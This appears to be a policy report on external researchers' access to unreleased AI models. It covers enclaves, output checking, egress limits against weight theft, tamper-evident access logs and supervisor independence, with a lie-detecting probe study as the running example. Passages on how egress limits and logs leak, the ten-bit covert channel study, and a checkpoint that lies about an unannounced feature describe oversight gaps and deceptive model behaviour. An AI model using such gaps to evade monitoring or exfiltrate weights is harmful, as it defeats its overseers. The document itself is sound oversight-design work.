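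More speculatively, *Auditor in a box* suggests replacing a human intermediary with a trusted language model that has access to both sides' secrets and reveals only the result. Agents already do long pieces of research on their own, so one could plausibly follow up surprises inside the enclave without asking for approval each time. But both sides would have to trust the agent. Outsiders would have good reason to distrust one built by the company under study, and a weaker open model might miss what they were looking for.

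### Where to run the lying study

The university team's study of lying fits the glass box best. The team needs activations from five layers but not the weights, so the interface can give it everything it asked for. If the interface returned only the probe's scores, the company wouldn't even have to reveal how long each row is.

The team would first write and test its code on an open model. Then it would spend a few weeks in interactive sessions on the unreleased checkpoint, using half of its prompts to choose a layer and train the probe. Finally, it would submit a fixed script to test the finished probe once on the other half. Only that last run would need line-by-line approval. Readers would have more reason to believe the result because the team couldn't adjust the probe afterwards.

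Sending code to the company would be cheaper, and letting the company see the team's prompts would matter less than usual. If the company saved the checkpoint on the day the team applied, it couldn't later train that copy on the prompts. It could still run a different model and return convincing activations. If the supervisor had recorded the checkpoint's fingerprint at the start, an enclave could show that the model it ran had the same one. A reading room would also suit the exploratory stage, and may be the only way to do that work until someone finishes the interface.

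## Checking what leaves the environment

A secure environment is only useful if researchers can take their results out of it, but those results can contain confidential information, as apparently happened at UK Biobank. Most secure data services therefore run an output check, in which staff review every result before it leaves. Statisticians call this statistical disclosure control. Its rules protect the people in a dataset, but many of them do nothing to protect a model.

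### Rules for tables about people

The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* (Griffiths, Greci and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of an industry with only two companies to explain why every statistic should cover at least three people or firms. If a researcher publishes the two companies' combined turnover of £1,000,000, a company that turned over £400,000 can subtract its own figure and learn that its rival turned over £600,000. If the total included a third company, the first company could not tell how the other two divided the rest. In practice, data owners set the minimum anywhere from three to 30, and ONS uses 10. OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* tells researchers to remove counts of seven or fewer and round the others.

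A minimum count doesn't protect a firm that makes up most of a total. If a supermarket chain accounts for 95% of the sales of 12 shops, publishing the total roughly reveals the chain's sales. Linehan and Dineen's *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data* lists two dominance rules that Ireland's statistics office uses to prevent this. The (n, k) rule blocks a total if the n largest contributors make up more than k% of it. The p% rule blocks a total if one contributor could use it to estimate another's figure to within p%.

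Statistics Denmark's *Output checking* also warns against group disclosure. If an output shows that all 15 patients at a clinic tested positive, anyone who knows that a neighbour went there learns the neighbour's result, even though 15 is an acceptable count.

Checkers can make exceptions to these rules. Griffiths and colleagues point out that services often release a count of two or three cases of a rare cancer for the whole UK, because nobody could work out who the patients are. Sometimes a result matters enough to publish even if it identifies someone. For example, one patient's severe reaction in a drug trial might be a reason to withdraw the drug.

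OpenSAFELY has two trained people check each result independently. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024) also recommends two checkers, with the second looking only at what the first has passed. It advises checkers to assess whether a result discloses something confidential and to leave its scientific quality to the researchers.

OpenSAFELY aims to respond within five working days. In an undated notice, *Service updates*, ONS asked researchers to allow at least 10 because demand was high. HBS (2026), which provides health data for research in Northern Ireland, allows up to 20 for most final results. Careless requests slow the work. About 30% of OpenSAFELY's rejections are for unrounded counts, and about 25% for results with too little explanation. Staff at a 2018 workshop recalled one researcher who wanted 800 files on the same day.

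### Differencing and the privacy budget

Two tables can each pass the minimum count and still give someone away together. Suppose one table shows that 11 people at a firm earn 50,000 on average, and another shows that 10 of them earn 48,000 on average. Both satisfy a minimum count of 10. But anyone who has both can calculate the eleventh person's pay:

11 × 50,000 − 10 × 48,000 = 550,000 − 480,000 = 70,000

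This is called differencing. A checker who sees only the second table has no reason to stop it, and the first may have been released a year earlier in someone else's paper. Griffiths and colleagues suggest keeping a copy of everything a service releases. This helps, but nobody can compare a new table with every combination of thousands of old ones.

Differential privacy is a more formal answer. Instead of publishing exact results, the data holder adds random noise to them. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, M the noisy procedure, and S any set of possible results. The procedure satisfies differential privacy if

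P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

A small ε means that the results would look much the same whatever any one person's record contained. The ε values of successive releases add up, so the data holder can set a maximum total, called the privacy budget, and stop answering questions once researchers reach it.

If nobody in the pay example earns more than 100,000 and each average uses an ε of 1, the standard method would put the two published averages off by about 9,000 and 10,000 on average. Anyone who repeated the subtraction would get the eleventh person's pay wrong by an average of about 150,000, which makes the attempt pointless. The noise also makes the published averages nearly useless because the group is so small, whereas with 11,000 people the typical error would be about 9.

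### What results can disclose about a model

Both methods hide one record among many. They do little for an AI company, which isn't trying to hide one weight among a trillion. An AUROC calculated from 3,000 replies would pass a minimum-count check even if its caption revealed the model's design.

Charnock and colleagues warn that grey-box access may reveal architectural details such as the length of a model's activation vectors. McCann-Sayles and Verma consider even the size of the weights potentially sensitive. Outsiders can sometimes infer some of a model's parameters from enough of its outputs. Researchers who have read internal documents might also disclose a trade secret, such as where the company got its training data, in a sentence of background.

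Dangerous knowledge can be harder to handle. A paper can report that 12% of attempts got past a safeguard without printing the attempts, but sometimes the finding is itself the dangerous method, and then somebody has to weigh the benefit of publishing it against the harm.

Hurel and colleagues sort the risks of outside access into seven categories, including stolen passwords, tampering with the model, and access that continues after it should have ended. Checking results before they leave the environment can't do much about those three. It is more useful against accidental exposure and against people who try to reconstruct the model's abilities from what they take away.

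Differencing also has an equivalent for models. Suppose one team reports that its probe works best at layer 40, and another reports that the best layer for the same model is halfway through. Neither report reveals the number of layers alone, but together they show that the model has about 80. Checkers therefore need to know what earlier teams published about the same model, including teams that worked in a different environment.

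Machine learning models that researchers train during a project need particular care because, as Green and colleagues explain, they may contain records from their training data or allow someone to infer them. Green and colleagues think most such models are neither definitely safe nor definitely unsafe. ONS lets researchers use machine learning if they take out only static results, such as tables, charts, reports or code, and doesn't let them export the trained model files.

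Under the ONS rule, a probe would have to stay in the environment because it is a small trained model. So would an NLA, the tool that turns activations into text. The rule seems clearly right for an NLA, which contains modified copies of the model, because exporting them would come close to exporting the weights. Green and colleagues see less risk in a model that people can query only under monitoring and with a limit on requests. Later teams could use a probe or an NLA inside the environment on those terms.

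### How much data is a model?

Another kind of check looks at a file's size rather than its meaning. The following numbers are hypothetical.

Take a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. Its weights fill 1 terabyte (TB). The model has 100 layers, and at each layer it represents a token as a row of 16,384 numbers of two bytes each. One token therefore produces

100 × 16,384 × 2 = 3,276,800 bytes

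or about 3.3 megabytes (MB) of activations. After about 305,000 tokens, the activations take up as much space as the weights. That isn't much text. If a team collects 3,000 replies of 100 tokens each, it has 300,000 tokens.

| What the team takes out | Size | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at all layers, for every token | 983 GB | 98% |
| Activations at five layers, for every token | 49 GB | 4.9% |
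| Activations at five layers, averaged over each reply | 0.49 GB | 0.05% |
| One two-byte probe score per reply | 6 KB | 0.0000006% |

A team that trains its probe inside the environment and takes out only the scores exports about 160 million times less data than one that takes everything.

But two files of the same size can contain very different amounts of information. A terabyte of activations isn't a copy of the model that someone could run, and much of it is repetitive because similar text produces similar activations. Even a 6 KB file can be very damaging, because it can hold about a thousand words, enough to summarize how the company trained the model.

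File size still sets an upper limit, because 10 GB of files can't carry more than 10 GB of information. Stealing all the weights of the illustrative model would mean moving close to a terabyte, unless the weights compress unusually well. This limit holds whatever the researcher intends, whereas data services mostly assume good faith. Green and colleagues find good evidence that researchers don't falsify results to extract data or hide information in their files. Good faith may be a reasonable assumption about economists studying wages, but a company shouldn't rely on it when someone could steal a copy of its most valuable product.

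The export limit has to apply to the whole project as well as to each day. At 10 GB a day, a team with a six-month permit could take out 1.8 TB, which is more than the entire model. Several teams might also combine their allowances, so somebody has to track the total across projects. The limit also has to be published carefully, because announcing that researchers may export up to 1% of a model's weights, or 10 GB, would reveal the model's size.

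### Controls at the exit

Security engineers call controls on outgoing data egress limits. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends restricting the speed, amount and format of this data, and reports that Anthropic uses egress limiting. It also suggests that servers send messages out only in reply to incoming requests. These measures are meant to make a large theft harder to carry out or easier to notice.

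Fixed formats are probably the most useful of these for research. If a result must be a number between 0 and 1 with three decimals, there are only 1,001 possibilities, so it can carry at most about 10 bits of information, even if the researcher tries to hide something in it. A free-text field or an image can hold far more, and a checker may not notice hidden information.

In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), two of whom work at Anthropic, tested how much a few bits can achieve. For each problem, a small Claude model attempted an answer, sent a larger model ten yes-or-no questions, and revised its answer using the replies, which totalled only ten bits. Of the problems that the small model had first failed but a larger one could solve, it then solved 23% to 72% on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones.

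Most of the improvement did not come from those bits, so the result is less alarming for anyone who relies on egress limits than it sounds. When the small model answered its own questions, it did nearly as well on most benchmarks. On school mathematics problems, for example, it solved 19% alone and 23% with help, and on one set of harder competition problems it did better alone. Rinberg and colleagues also reduced a model's answer to about 3% of its original size by rewriting it concisely and then compressing it, which seems more relevant to egress limits. A limit that looks strict for ordinary text could therefore let through about 30 times as much as the person who set it intended.

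The glass-box design also relies on egress limits. According to *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, its governed exit bounds the risk of extraction. The bound holds only if the enclave's hardware keeps the weights in, the interface doesn't reveal them, and there is no other way out. A reading room doesn't meet the last condition. The interface is unfinished, so nobody knows how strong the bound is in practice. Even a strong bound on extraction wouldn't separate dangerous sentences from harmless ones.

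### Who should check

The company is best placed to recognise its own secrets. An outsider might not realise that the labels on a graph reveal the length of a row of activations. But the company also has a stake in the findings, and under private agreements companies already redact some of what evaluators write.

Statistics Denmark distinguishes two mistakes in output checking, releasing a result that discloses sensitive information and holding back a result that is safe. The first harms an AI company, while the second harms researchers and the public. A company that did the checking alone would therefore probably hold back far too much, even if its staff were honest. Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage from "concerning model behaviours" among the security risks of outside access. This is certainly a risk for the company, but if a checker could block a paper on that ground, outside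 researchers could publish only favourable findings.

Data services have had a milder version of this problem. Some government departments are sensitive about results, and some data owners insist on seeing them before release. Green and colleagues advise services to ask exactly what the owner is checking for, and to keep the owner's role advisory as far as possible. Griffiths and colleagues describe a dispute that a court had to settle. Britain's Department of Health refused to publish figures on late abortions because some counts were very small. In 2011 the High Court ruled that the department should publish them, because compiling the data into statistics had made it anonymous.

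For AI, it would be sensible to have two checkers with different employers. One would come from the company's "clean team", which *Frontier AI Auditing* defines as staff who can see confidential information but are insulated from competitive decisions. The other would work for the supervisor. The company would list in advance which facts about the model are secret, much as England's Department for Education has its own disclosure rules for its data in the ONS service (DfE, 2024). The clean team could block a result only by pointing to an item on that list. If the two checkers disagreed, the supervisor would decide within a few days, with help from an outside specialist if the question was whether a finding is dangerous.

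The clean team would also have to withhold unpublished results from colleagues who plan the launch or talk to the press. Even so, having company staff check outputs would, at the most sensitive moment, take away some of the privacy that *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* recommends for evaluators.

It would be better to settle most objections before there is a result. In the trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute that Beers and Toner describe, each side could approve or deny every computation. If the company has to approve the format of the results before the test runs, it can protect its design but can't tell whether the numbers will embarrass it. Afterwards, the checkers only need to confirm that the file matches the agreed format. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review already slow such evaluations down, and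 settling the format early would avoid adding a long argument over every result.

Agreeing on the format beforehand doesn't work for unexpected findings. The checkers have to judge those after the fact, and the company will know what the findings say.

### Clearing the results of the lying study

Suppose the university team has finished testing its probe on the unreleased checkpoint, which happens to have the dimensions of the illustrative model. It asks to take out the following:

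| Item | What it could disclose | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC and share of lies caught, at five layers | Very little, since ten rounded numbers carry about 100 bits | Release |
| Exact layer numbers | The model's depth, if combined with other papers | Replace with "early", "middle" or "late" |
| 3,000 probe scores | Little, in 6 KB of fixed-format numbers | Release |
| The trained probe, 16,384 numbers for each layer | The length of a row, and possibly how to evade the detector | Keep inside |
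| Twenty sample lies | Unannounced features or dangerous instructions | Read each one, and cut where necessary |
| Analysis code | Details of the company's interface | Release after review |

The main result is that the best probe catches 40% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. The company's checker objects that the figure is unreliable. Half of the 3,000 replies went into training the probe, and if half of the rest were honest, a 1% false-alarm rate means only seven or eight false alarms. The criticism is fair, and the team should report how uncertain the figure is. But it concerns the quality of the research, so it gives the checkers no reason to hold the result back. The company can publish its own response.

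The checker would have a better reason to object to one of the sample lies, in which the checkpoint denies having a feature that the company hasn't announced. The team could replace that example or describe it in general terms without changing its conclusions.

If the probe stays inside the environment, other researchers can't verify the result from the paper alone. The environment would have to store the probe with the checkpoint and the test prompts so that another accredited team could rerun the test.

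## Access logs and who reads them

Output checks cover what researchers take out of a secure environment but not what they look at inside it, so data services also keep access logs, which record who did what to the protected material and when. Several laws require these logs but are less specific about who must read them.

### What the law requires

The security rule under HIPAA, the main US law on health information, applies to hospitals, insurers and their contractors. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive applies to police forces and other authorities that deal with crime. The European Health Data Space Regulation covers the secure environments in which researchers will use health data.

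| Rules | Operations to log | What an entry must show | Who must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA security rule | Activity in any system with electronic health information | Not specified, but every user needs a unique name or number | The organisation itself, "regularly" |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 25 | Collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination, erasure | For consultation and disclosure: reason, date, time and, where possible, who looked and who received the data | No fixed reader, but the supervisor can demand the logs |
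| European Health Data Space, Article 73 | Access to the environment and activities in it | Enough to identify the user | Regular audits, including by third parties |

The American rule is the loosest. eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* requires organisations to have mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in their systems. A companion rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires them to review the records regularly. The US health department concedes in *Understanding the Importance of Audit Controls* (2017) that the security rule doesn't specify what to collect or how often to review it.

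Article 25 of the directive is much more precise. It also lets an authority use the logs only to check that its use of data was lawful, monitor itself, protect the data, and support criminal proceedings. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, applies the equivalent British duty to any IT database these authorities run.

The European Union's health data regulation requires access logs to be kept for at least one year. Operators must keep activity logs for as long as an auditor would need them. The European Commission has until March 2027 to settle the technical details. *D7.4 Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies* (Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues, 2026) offers the Commission expert advice, but it isn't binding and doesn't prescribe particular technologies.

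### One entry

OpenSAFELY publishes a log of the code it runs on GP records. This is one entry, without the researcher's name:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Failed |
| Organisation | University of Bristol |
| Project | Investigating events following COVID-19 |
| Workspace | post-covid-respiratory-v4 |
| User | (a named researcher) |
| Jobs | 1/904 |
| Backend | TPP, a company that stores GP records |
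| Started | 9 September 2025, 16:42:53 UTC |

The entry covers most of what Article 25 requires, though it gives the project instead of the reason. But a log identifies the account, and someone other than its owner may be using it. At UK Biobank, one hospital blamed a postgraduate who had borrowed a colleague's login, and even a perfect log would have recorded only the colleague's account.

### Hash chains

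HHS warns that intruders or malicious insiders can alter an unprotected log to cover their tracks. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Each entry gets a hash (the kind of short fingerprint that enclaves use to identify code), computed from the entry together with the previous hash. For three entries e₁, e₂ and e₃,

h₁ = H(e₁)

h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂)

h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃)

where H computes the fingerprint and ‖ joins two pieces of text. Suppose an insider edits the second entry to hide a large export. The fingerprints below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

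| Entry | Original fingerprint | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 09:02, user 17 logs in | a3f1 | a3f1 |
| 2. 09:15, user 17 exports 40 files (edited to "4 files") | 7c09 | d846 |
| 3. 09:31, user 17 logs out | e52b | 19fa |

Changing the second entry also changes the fingerprint computed for the third, which depends on the second. If an insider changes only the text, anyone can find the mismatch by recomputing the chain.

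An insider who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute every later fingerprint, leaving no mismatch. To prevent this, someone else has to hold a copy of the latest fingerprint. If the operator sends it to the supervisor every evening, an insider can't rewrite an earlier day's entries without creating a mismatch with the supervisor's copy. The supervisor stores one short string a day and can't read the entries from it.

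The chain protects only entries recorded before the last fingerprint went to the supervisor. An operator can still change later entries, and can leave an event out or record it falsely in the first place.

### A log anyone can read

OpenSAFELY goes further by making the log public. Its *User, project, and organisation Event Logs added* (2023) describes a list of every job request the platform has ever run, with separate pages for each user, project and organisation. Anyone can keep a copy, so the operator would risk being caught if it removed a request. The log also includes failed requests, which made up 11 of the 25 listed between 4 and 12 September 2025.

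The public can usually read the code too. According to the Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group that builds OpenSAFELY, researchers must put their code on GitHub, a site for sharing software, before it runs. GitHub's version-control system links successive versions by their hashes, so the code's history is already a kind of hash chain. OpenSAFELY lets some code stay private while an analysis is in progress, but publishes it with the results. If a team never finishes, OpenSAFELY publishes the code no later than 12 months after it ran on real records. Most secure environments publish only a list of approved projects, so outsiders can see what researchers promised to do but not what they did.

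OpenSAFELY can be this open because researchers write their code using dummy data, so the code contains nothing about patients. However, OpenSAFELY's *Log File Security Policy* warns that the technical log files a program produces as it runs may contain small amounts of patient-level data, and researchers view these files inside the secure environment.

### Whether logs change behaviour

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) provides the best evidence, from a trial at a large academic medical centre. Between January and July 2018, the centre's monitoring system flagged 444 medical staff who had opened the records of patients they weren't treating. The centre emailed 219 of them, chosen at random, the same night to say that they had opened a record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access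 violates privacy. The other 225 received no email, and the centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over.

Four of the 219 people who got the email (2%) opened records without permission again, compared with 90 of the 225 who didn't get it (40%). Those 90 people did so another 326 times, and in 313 of those cases they went back to the same patient's records.

The system logged both groups, so the test measured the effect of responding to the log, not the effect of logging itself. That effect seems to be very large. When nobody responded, two in five people carried on.

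The result warrants some caution. The paper calls the trial "nonrandomized" even though its methods section says the centre selected staff randomly. The same section describes a statistical test on hospitals' Medicaid costs, which looks like a leftover from another paper. Culbertson works for Protenus, a company that sells this kind of monitoring. The difference between the groups is so large that these problems probably don't explain it, but the trial covered only one institution. Most of the repeat offenders also seem to have been curious about a particular person. An email would be less likely to deter somebody stealing a model for a rival company or a foreign government.

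*Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* reports similar evidence from a survey of 303 staff at a Taiwanese hospital. Staff who thought punishment was more certain or more severe were more willing to follow the privacy policy, and computer monitoring affected how much the certainty of punishment mattered. But the survey measured only what staff said they intended to do.

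### Unread logs

For a year from April 2011, someone used the login of a former employee of a doctor's office to open patient records daily at Memorial Healthcare System, an American hospital operator. This affected 80,000 people. HHS's *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* reports that the operator had policies on access but had failed to review its records of system activity regularly.

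Public bodies have similar problems. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Family Responsibility Office* (2026) found that 43 people who had left the office, which enforces child support, could still get into confidential databases. The Western Standard reports that the office had not carried out required audits of database access for five years. In 2022, inspectors found that most British police forces could monitor their staff's use of IT, but saw little evidence that forces used this to look for corruption, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Home Office*. The inspectorate's own statement, HMICFRS's *Too easy for the wrong people to join and stay*, mentions "a lack of effective monitoring of officers' IT use".

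None of this shows how common the problem is, since cases like Memorial's come to light because something went wrong. The broadest evidence is old and rather vague. HHS OIG's *Not All Recommended Fraud Safeguards Have Been Implemented in Hospital EHR Technology* surveyed 864 American hospitals receiving incentive payments in 2012 and found that nearly all had the recommended audit functions but might not be using them fully.

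A rule for AI models should therefore specify who reads the log and how soon, as well as what goes into it. It should also require an automatic email to the account holder after any unusual request, like the hospital's. These emails would cost almost nothing to send, and they would alert someone whose login a colleague had borrowed.

### What to log when the data are a model

Article 25's list of operations translates surprisingly well.

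| Operation in the directive | Equivalent for a model | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Saving a checkpoint | Date and fingerprint of the weights |
| Consultation | Sending a query, capturing activations, computing gradients | User, permit, checkpoint, layers, number of tokens |
| Alteration | Fine-tuning, editing weights, pushing activations during a run | The change, with fingerprints of the weights before and after |
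| Disclosure | Exporting results | Size and fingerprint of each file, recipient, checkers' decisions |
| Combination | Merging two models | Fingerprints of both and of the result |
| Erasure | Deleting a checkpoint | Who ordered it and why |

The company saves and deletes the checkpoints, so the log has to cover its actions as well as the researcher's. Otherwise a checkpoint could disappear halfway through a study with no record of who deleted it.

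The log can record the prompt, the settings and the checkpoint instead of the activations, which would soon take up more space than the model. Somebody can then recompute the activations later, apart from small rounding differences. The log should also keep the running totals that export limits depend on.

When a log entry names a checkpoint, the supervisor has only the operator's word that the researcher saw that checkpoint. Attestation, the chip's signed statement of what an enclave has loaded, could provide better evidence. The enclave would add the fingerprint of the weights to each session's log entry. The supervisor would compare that fingerprint with the one it received when the company saved the checkpoint, and a mismatch would show that the company had given the researcher different weights.

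The fingerprint must cover more than the weights. A hidden instruction placed before every prompt, a filter on the answers, or code that shifts the model's activations can make a model behave better without changing the weights. The statement should therefore include the code, the standing instructions and the settings.

### What the log reveals about the researcher

An AI company that reads the access logs from a study of its model learns what the researchers suspect, and it can change the next version before they publish. A statistics office can also see from its logs that an economist keeps comparing wages in two regions, but it has little reason to care and can't change last year's wages.

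Prompts are the most revealing part of an access log. If a company reads a few hundred conversations in which researchers give the model a reason to lie about its abilities, it can easily tell what hypothesis they are testing. The company could train the next version on those conversations, so that the model passes this test but still lies in other situations. It could also prepare a rebuttal, publish first, or delay answering the researchers' technical questions.

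Letting the company see researchers' access logs could help it fix a dangerous flaw early, which would benefit the public. But researchers can report a serious flaw as soon as they are sure of it, without the company following every step that led there. The company could also point to health records, where the European Union wants patients to be able to see who opened their file, when, and what they looked at, and claim the same right as the model's owner. Unlike a patient, though, the company is selling something that the research might discredit.

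The simplest protection would be a rule like the one in Article 25 that limits how the logs can be used. A company could use them to investigate theft or misuse, but not to train models, plan publicity or decide on future applications. The rule would be hard to enforce, because engineers who have read the prompts can't forget them, and nobody could easily prove what gave them an idea for a new training set.

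It would be safer if the supervisor held the full log and the company saw only what it needs for security. To notice a theft, the company needs to know who is connected, how much they are reading and how much data is leaving, but it doesn't need the prompts. Volumes and times would still reveal something about the research, particularly if the team suddenly concentrated on one layer, but much less than the full log would. The supervisor would have to watch the full log for misuse that volumes don't show. Public bodies have left their logs unread, which suggests that the supervisor would need automatic alarms and staff with time to answer them.

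This division only works if the company can't get the prompts another way. On an ordinary server, the company's own software could record everything, including what the official log leaves out. Researchers would have to send their prompts straight into an enclave, or the company would have to switch off its own recording, as the Commission can already demand when it evaluates a model under the AI Act.

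The public log could contain a commitment in place of each prompt:

c = H(r ‖ p)

Here p is the prompt and r is a long random number that the team keeps secret. If r were left out, someone could guess likely prompts and compare their fingerprints with the log. When the team later reveals p and r, anyone can recompute c and confirm that the team used this prompt at the time, so the team can't swap in more flattering questions afterwards.

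OpenSAFELY's 12-month limit is a good model for the delay. The prompts could become public with the paper, or a year after the first run if no paper appears, except for any that the output checkers consider dangerous. Companies should find the temporary secrecy easier to accept if they know they will eventually see everything.

### Logging refusals

Most access logs record what researchers did, but if the holder is also under study, the log should also record what the holder prevented. EU health data access bodies will have to explain their refusals, and OpenSAFELY's audit of output checking includes the changes that checkers ask for. An AI company's log could similarly include each application it opposed, each operation it blocked and each result it held back, along with its reason, the time it took and the supervisor's ruling. A missed deadline should count as a refusal, because otherwise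 a company could keep refusals out of the log by not answering.

A company may refuse a researcher to protect a real trade secret, so a single refusal rarely proves much. But fifty refusals might show that the company admits researchers who study how well its model writes code and objects to almost everyone who studies deception. The supervisor could publish the number of refusals by research topic and stated reason without revealing any trade secrets.

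### The log of the lying study

The university team testing a lie-detecting probe might leave the following entries. The team and the supervisor can read all of them. The company's clean team, which checks outputs, sees some before other staff do.

| Entry | What the company can read | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Application day: company saves the checkpoint, fingerprint 4be0 | Everything, at once | The entry, after the model's release |
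| 2. Week 2 of access: researcher runs 1,500 prompts and captures activations at five layers | User, time and volume at once, prompts after the delay | Prompts after the delay, minus dangerous ones |
| 3. Week 6: fixed script tests the probe on the other 1,500 prompts, attested fingerprint 4be0 | The same as for entry 2 | The same as for entry 2 |
| 4. Week 7: both checkers release the detection rates | Clean team at once, other staff on publication | The rates, on publication |
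| 5. Week 7: company's checker blocks one sample lie because it mentions an unannounced feature | Clean team only, until the company announces the feature | The ground for refusal, in the supervisor's totals |

The company can rule out a large theft without seeing any prompts. If the checkpoint has the same dimensions as the illustrative model and replies average 100 tokens, the second entry represents about 25 GB of activations, but the fourth records an export of less than a kilobyte.

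The matching fingerprints in the first and third entries show that the research team tested the checkpoint the company saved on application day. The company could still train the version it plans to sell on the team's prompts if it saw them early. It already knows from the public register that the team is studying lies, so the delay hides only which lies. The clean team will also learn something from the twenty sample lies, which it has to read before they can be exported. The research team could reduce this exposure by asking to export the samples last, once the rest of the paper is ready.

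## What makes a supervisor independent

A supervisor that approves researchers, rules on a company's objections and keeps the full access logs has to resist pressure from the company, and may also have to resist a government that wants the company to succeed. EU data protection law addresses both problems in detail in its rules for data protection authorities, the public bodies that police how companies and governments use personal data. These authorities mostly don't run research access themselves, but the rules on who hires, pays and dismisses their leaders could apply to a supervisor of AI models with few changes.

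### The rules for data protection authorities

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires every member state to have at least one such authority. Under Articles 51 to 59, which Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD, publishes as *CHAPTER VI*, a parliament, government, head of state or independent body appoints the members through a transparent procedure. Members serve for at least four years, may not take instructions from anybody, and may not hold a job that conflicts with their duties. The state can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the post. National law must also specify which jobs members and staff may not take after they leave, a point the Commission's rules for its AI evaluators do not address.

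The authority chooses and directs its own staff. The state must give it enough people, money and equipment, and a separate, public annual budget. In return, the authority publishes an annual report and sends it to parliament and the government.

The authority can demand any information it needs, audit a company, see all the personal data the company holds, and enter the premises to examine the computers. If it finds a breach, it can issue a warning, order changes, ban a use of data or impose a fine. Under Article 83, fines for the most serious breaches can reach €20 million or, for a business, 4% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. The same maximum applies to defying an authority's order or refusing to let it inspect. Each member state decides whether its authority can also fine public bodies.

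A company can challenge the authority's orders in court, and people who complained to the authority can sue if it ignores them or gives them no update for three months. An AI supervisor would need to be open to both kinds of challenge, because researchers could lose as much from a supervisor that never answers as a company could from a bad order.

### Three governments that lost in court

The GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, required authorities to act "with complete independence" but didn't define the phrase. Germany, Austria and Hungary each argued for a narrow reading and lost.

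German authorities that supervised private companies were subject to "state scrutiny", which in principle let the regional government influence their decisions or replace them with its own. Germany argued that an authority only had to be independent of the companies it supervised. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, because a regional government might want the data for tax or police work, be a partner or customer of the company, or favour a business that mattered to the local economy. The "mere risk" of political influence was enough, even without proof that any government had interfered, because an authority that expects to be overruled may give way in advance. The court called this "prior compliance".

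Governments have the same kinds of interest in AI. They buy frontier models and compete to attract AI companies' offices and data centres. A supervisor that a minister could overrule would fail for the reasons the court gave, even if the minister never used that power.

Under Austrian law, the members of the country's Data Protection Commission were independent and nobody could instruct them. In *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice found that this wasn't sufficient. The member who ran the commission's daily business was a federal official, whose civil-service superior could influence a promotion. Because the members could hold other jobs, they depended heavily on the office staff. Those staff were officials of the Federal Chancellery, which the commission was supposed to supervise. The Chancellor could also demand information about any of the commission's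 work at any time.

The Austrian Chancellor's right to information is relevant to access logs. If a minister could demand a supervisor's full logs, keeping them from the company would achieve little, because the minister could pass them on. The court objected to this right because it had no limits, so a narrower duty, such as reporting annually, would still be acceptable.

The court did not require Austria to give the commission its own budget. The GDPR later added that requirement.

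András Jóri became Hungary's data protection supervisor in September 2008 for a six-year term. Hungary then adopted a new constitution, abolished his office at the end of 2011 and created a new authority, whose head the president appointed for nine years on the prime minister's proposal. Hungary said that it was only changing the institution. *Commission v Hungary* (2014) accepts that a state may reorganise its supervisor, but not that it may cut a term short by doing so. If it could, every supervisor would work under the threat of a reorganisation.

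Germany had a more serious objection, which also applies to AI. Voters can remove a government whose ministers make bad decisions, but they can't remove an independent official. The court answered that parliament can still appoint a supervisor's leadership, define its powers and require reports, while courts check that it obeys the law. That seems right for decisions about individual permits. It is less convincing for decisions about whether the public should bear a serious risk in exchange for a new technology, which an AI supervisor should probably leave to elected politicians.

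### A short test

The GDPR and the three rulings suggest six questions to ask about any proposed supervisor.

| Question | Standard in EU data law | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its leaders? | Parliament, government, head of state or an independent body, by an open procedure | The company under study, or a minister choosing in private |
| Who can dismiss them? | The state, but only for serious misconduct or failure to meet the conditions of the post | Ending a term early, as Hungary did |
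| Who pays? | The state, through a separate public budget, with staff the authority picks | Officials on loan from a supervised body, as in Austria |
| What can it inspect? | All the personal data and other information it needs, plus premises and equipment | Whatever the company agrees to show |
| Whom can it penalise? | Companies, and in some countries public bodies | Nobody |
| Who can appeal, and to whom? | Anyone a decision binds, and people whose complaints it neglects, to a court | An appeal to the government, as in Germany |

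The first three questions are about independence, the next two are about power, and the last is about protecting everyone else from the supervisor. Most of the candidates for AI do well on either independence or power and badly on the other.

### Independent but slow

Independence doesn't guarantee prompt enforcement. In 2013 the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems complained to Ireland's Data Protection Commission about Facebook's transfers of personal data to the United States. The commission fined Facebook's parent company, Meta, €1.2 billion over such transfers in May 2023, almost ten years later. The commission had proposed only to stop the transfers, but authorities in other countries objected, and the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, required it to add the fine.

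The Irish commission had answers to both criticisms. Lawsuits took up much of the decade, during which the Court of Justice struck down two successive agreements on data transfers. The commission also thought a fine on top of the order would be disproportionate. A single case can't establish how often authorities are slow or reluctant, and this one was unusually complicated. But it ended in what was then the largest fine under the GDPR, so a company that hoped to outlast the supervisor would still have had to pay heavily.

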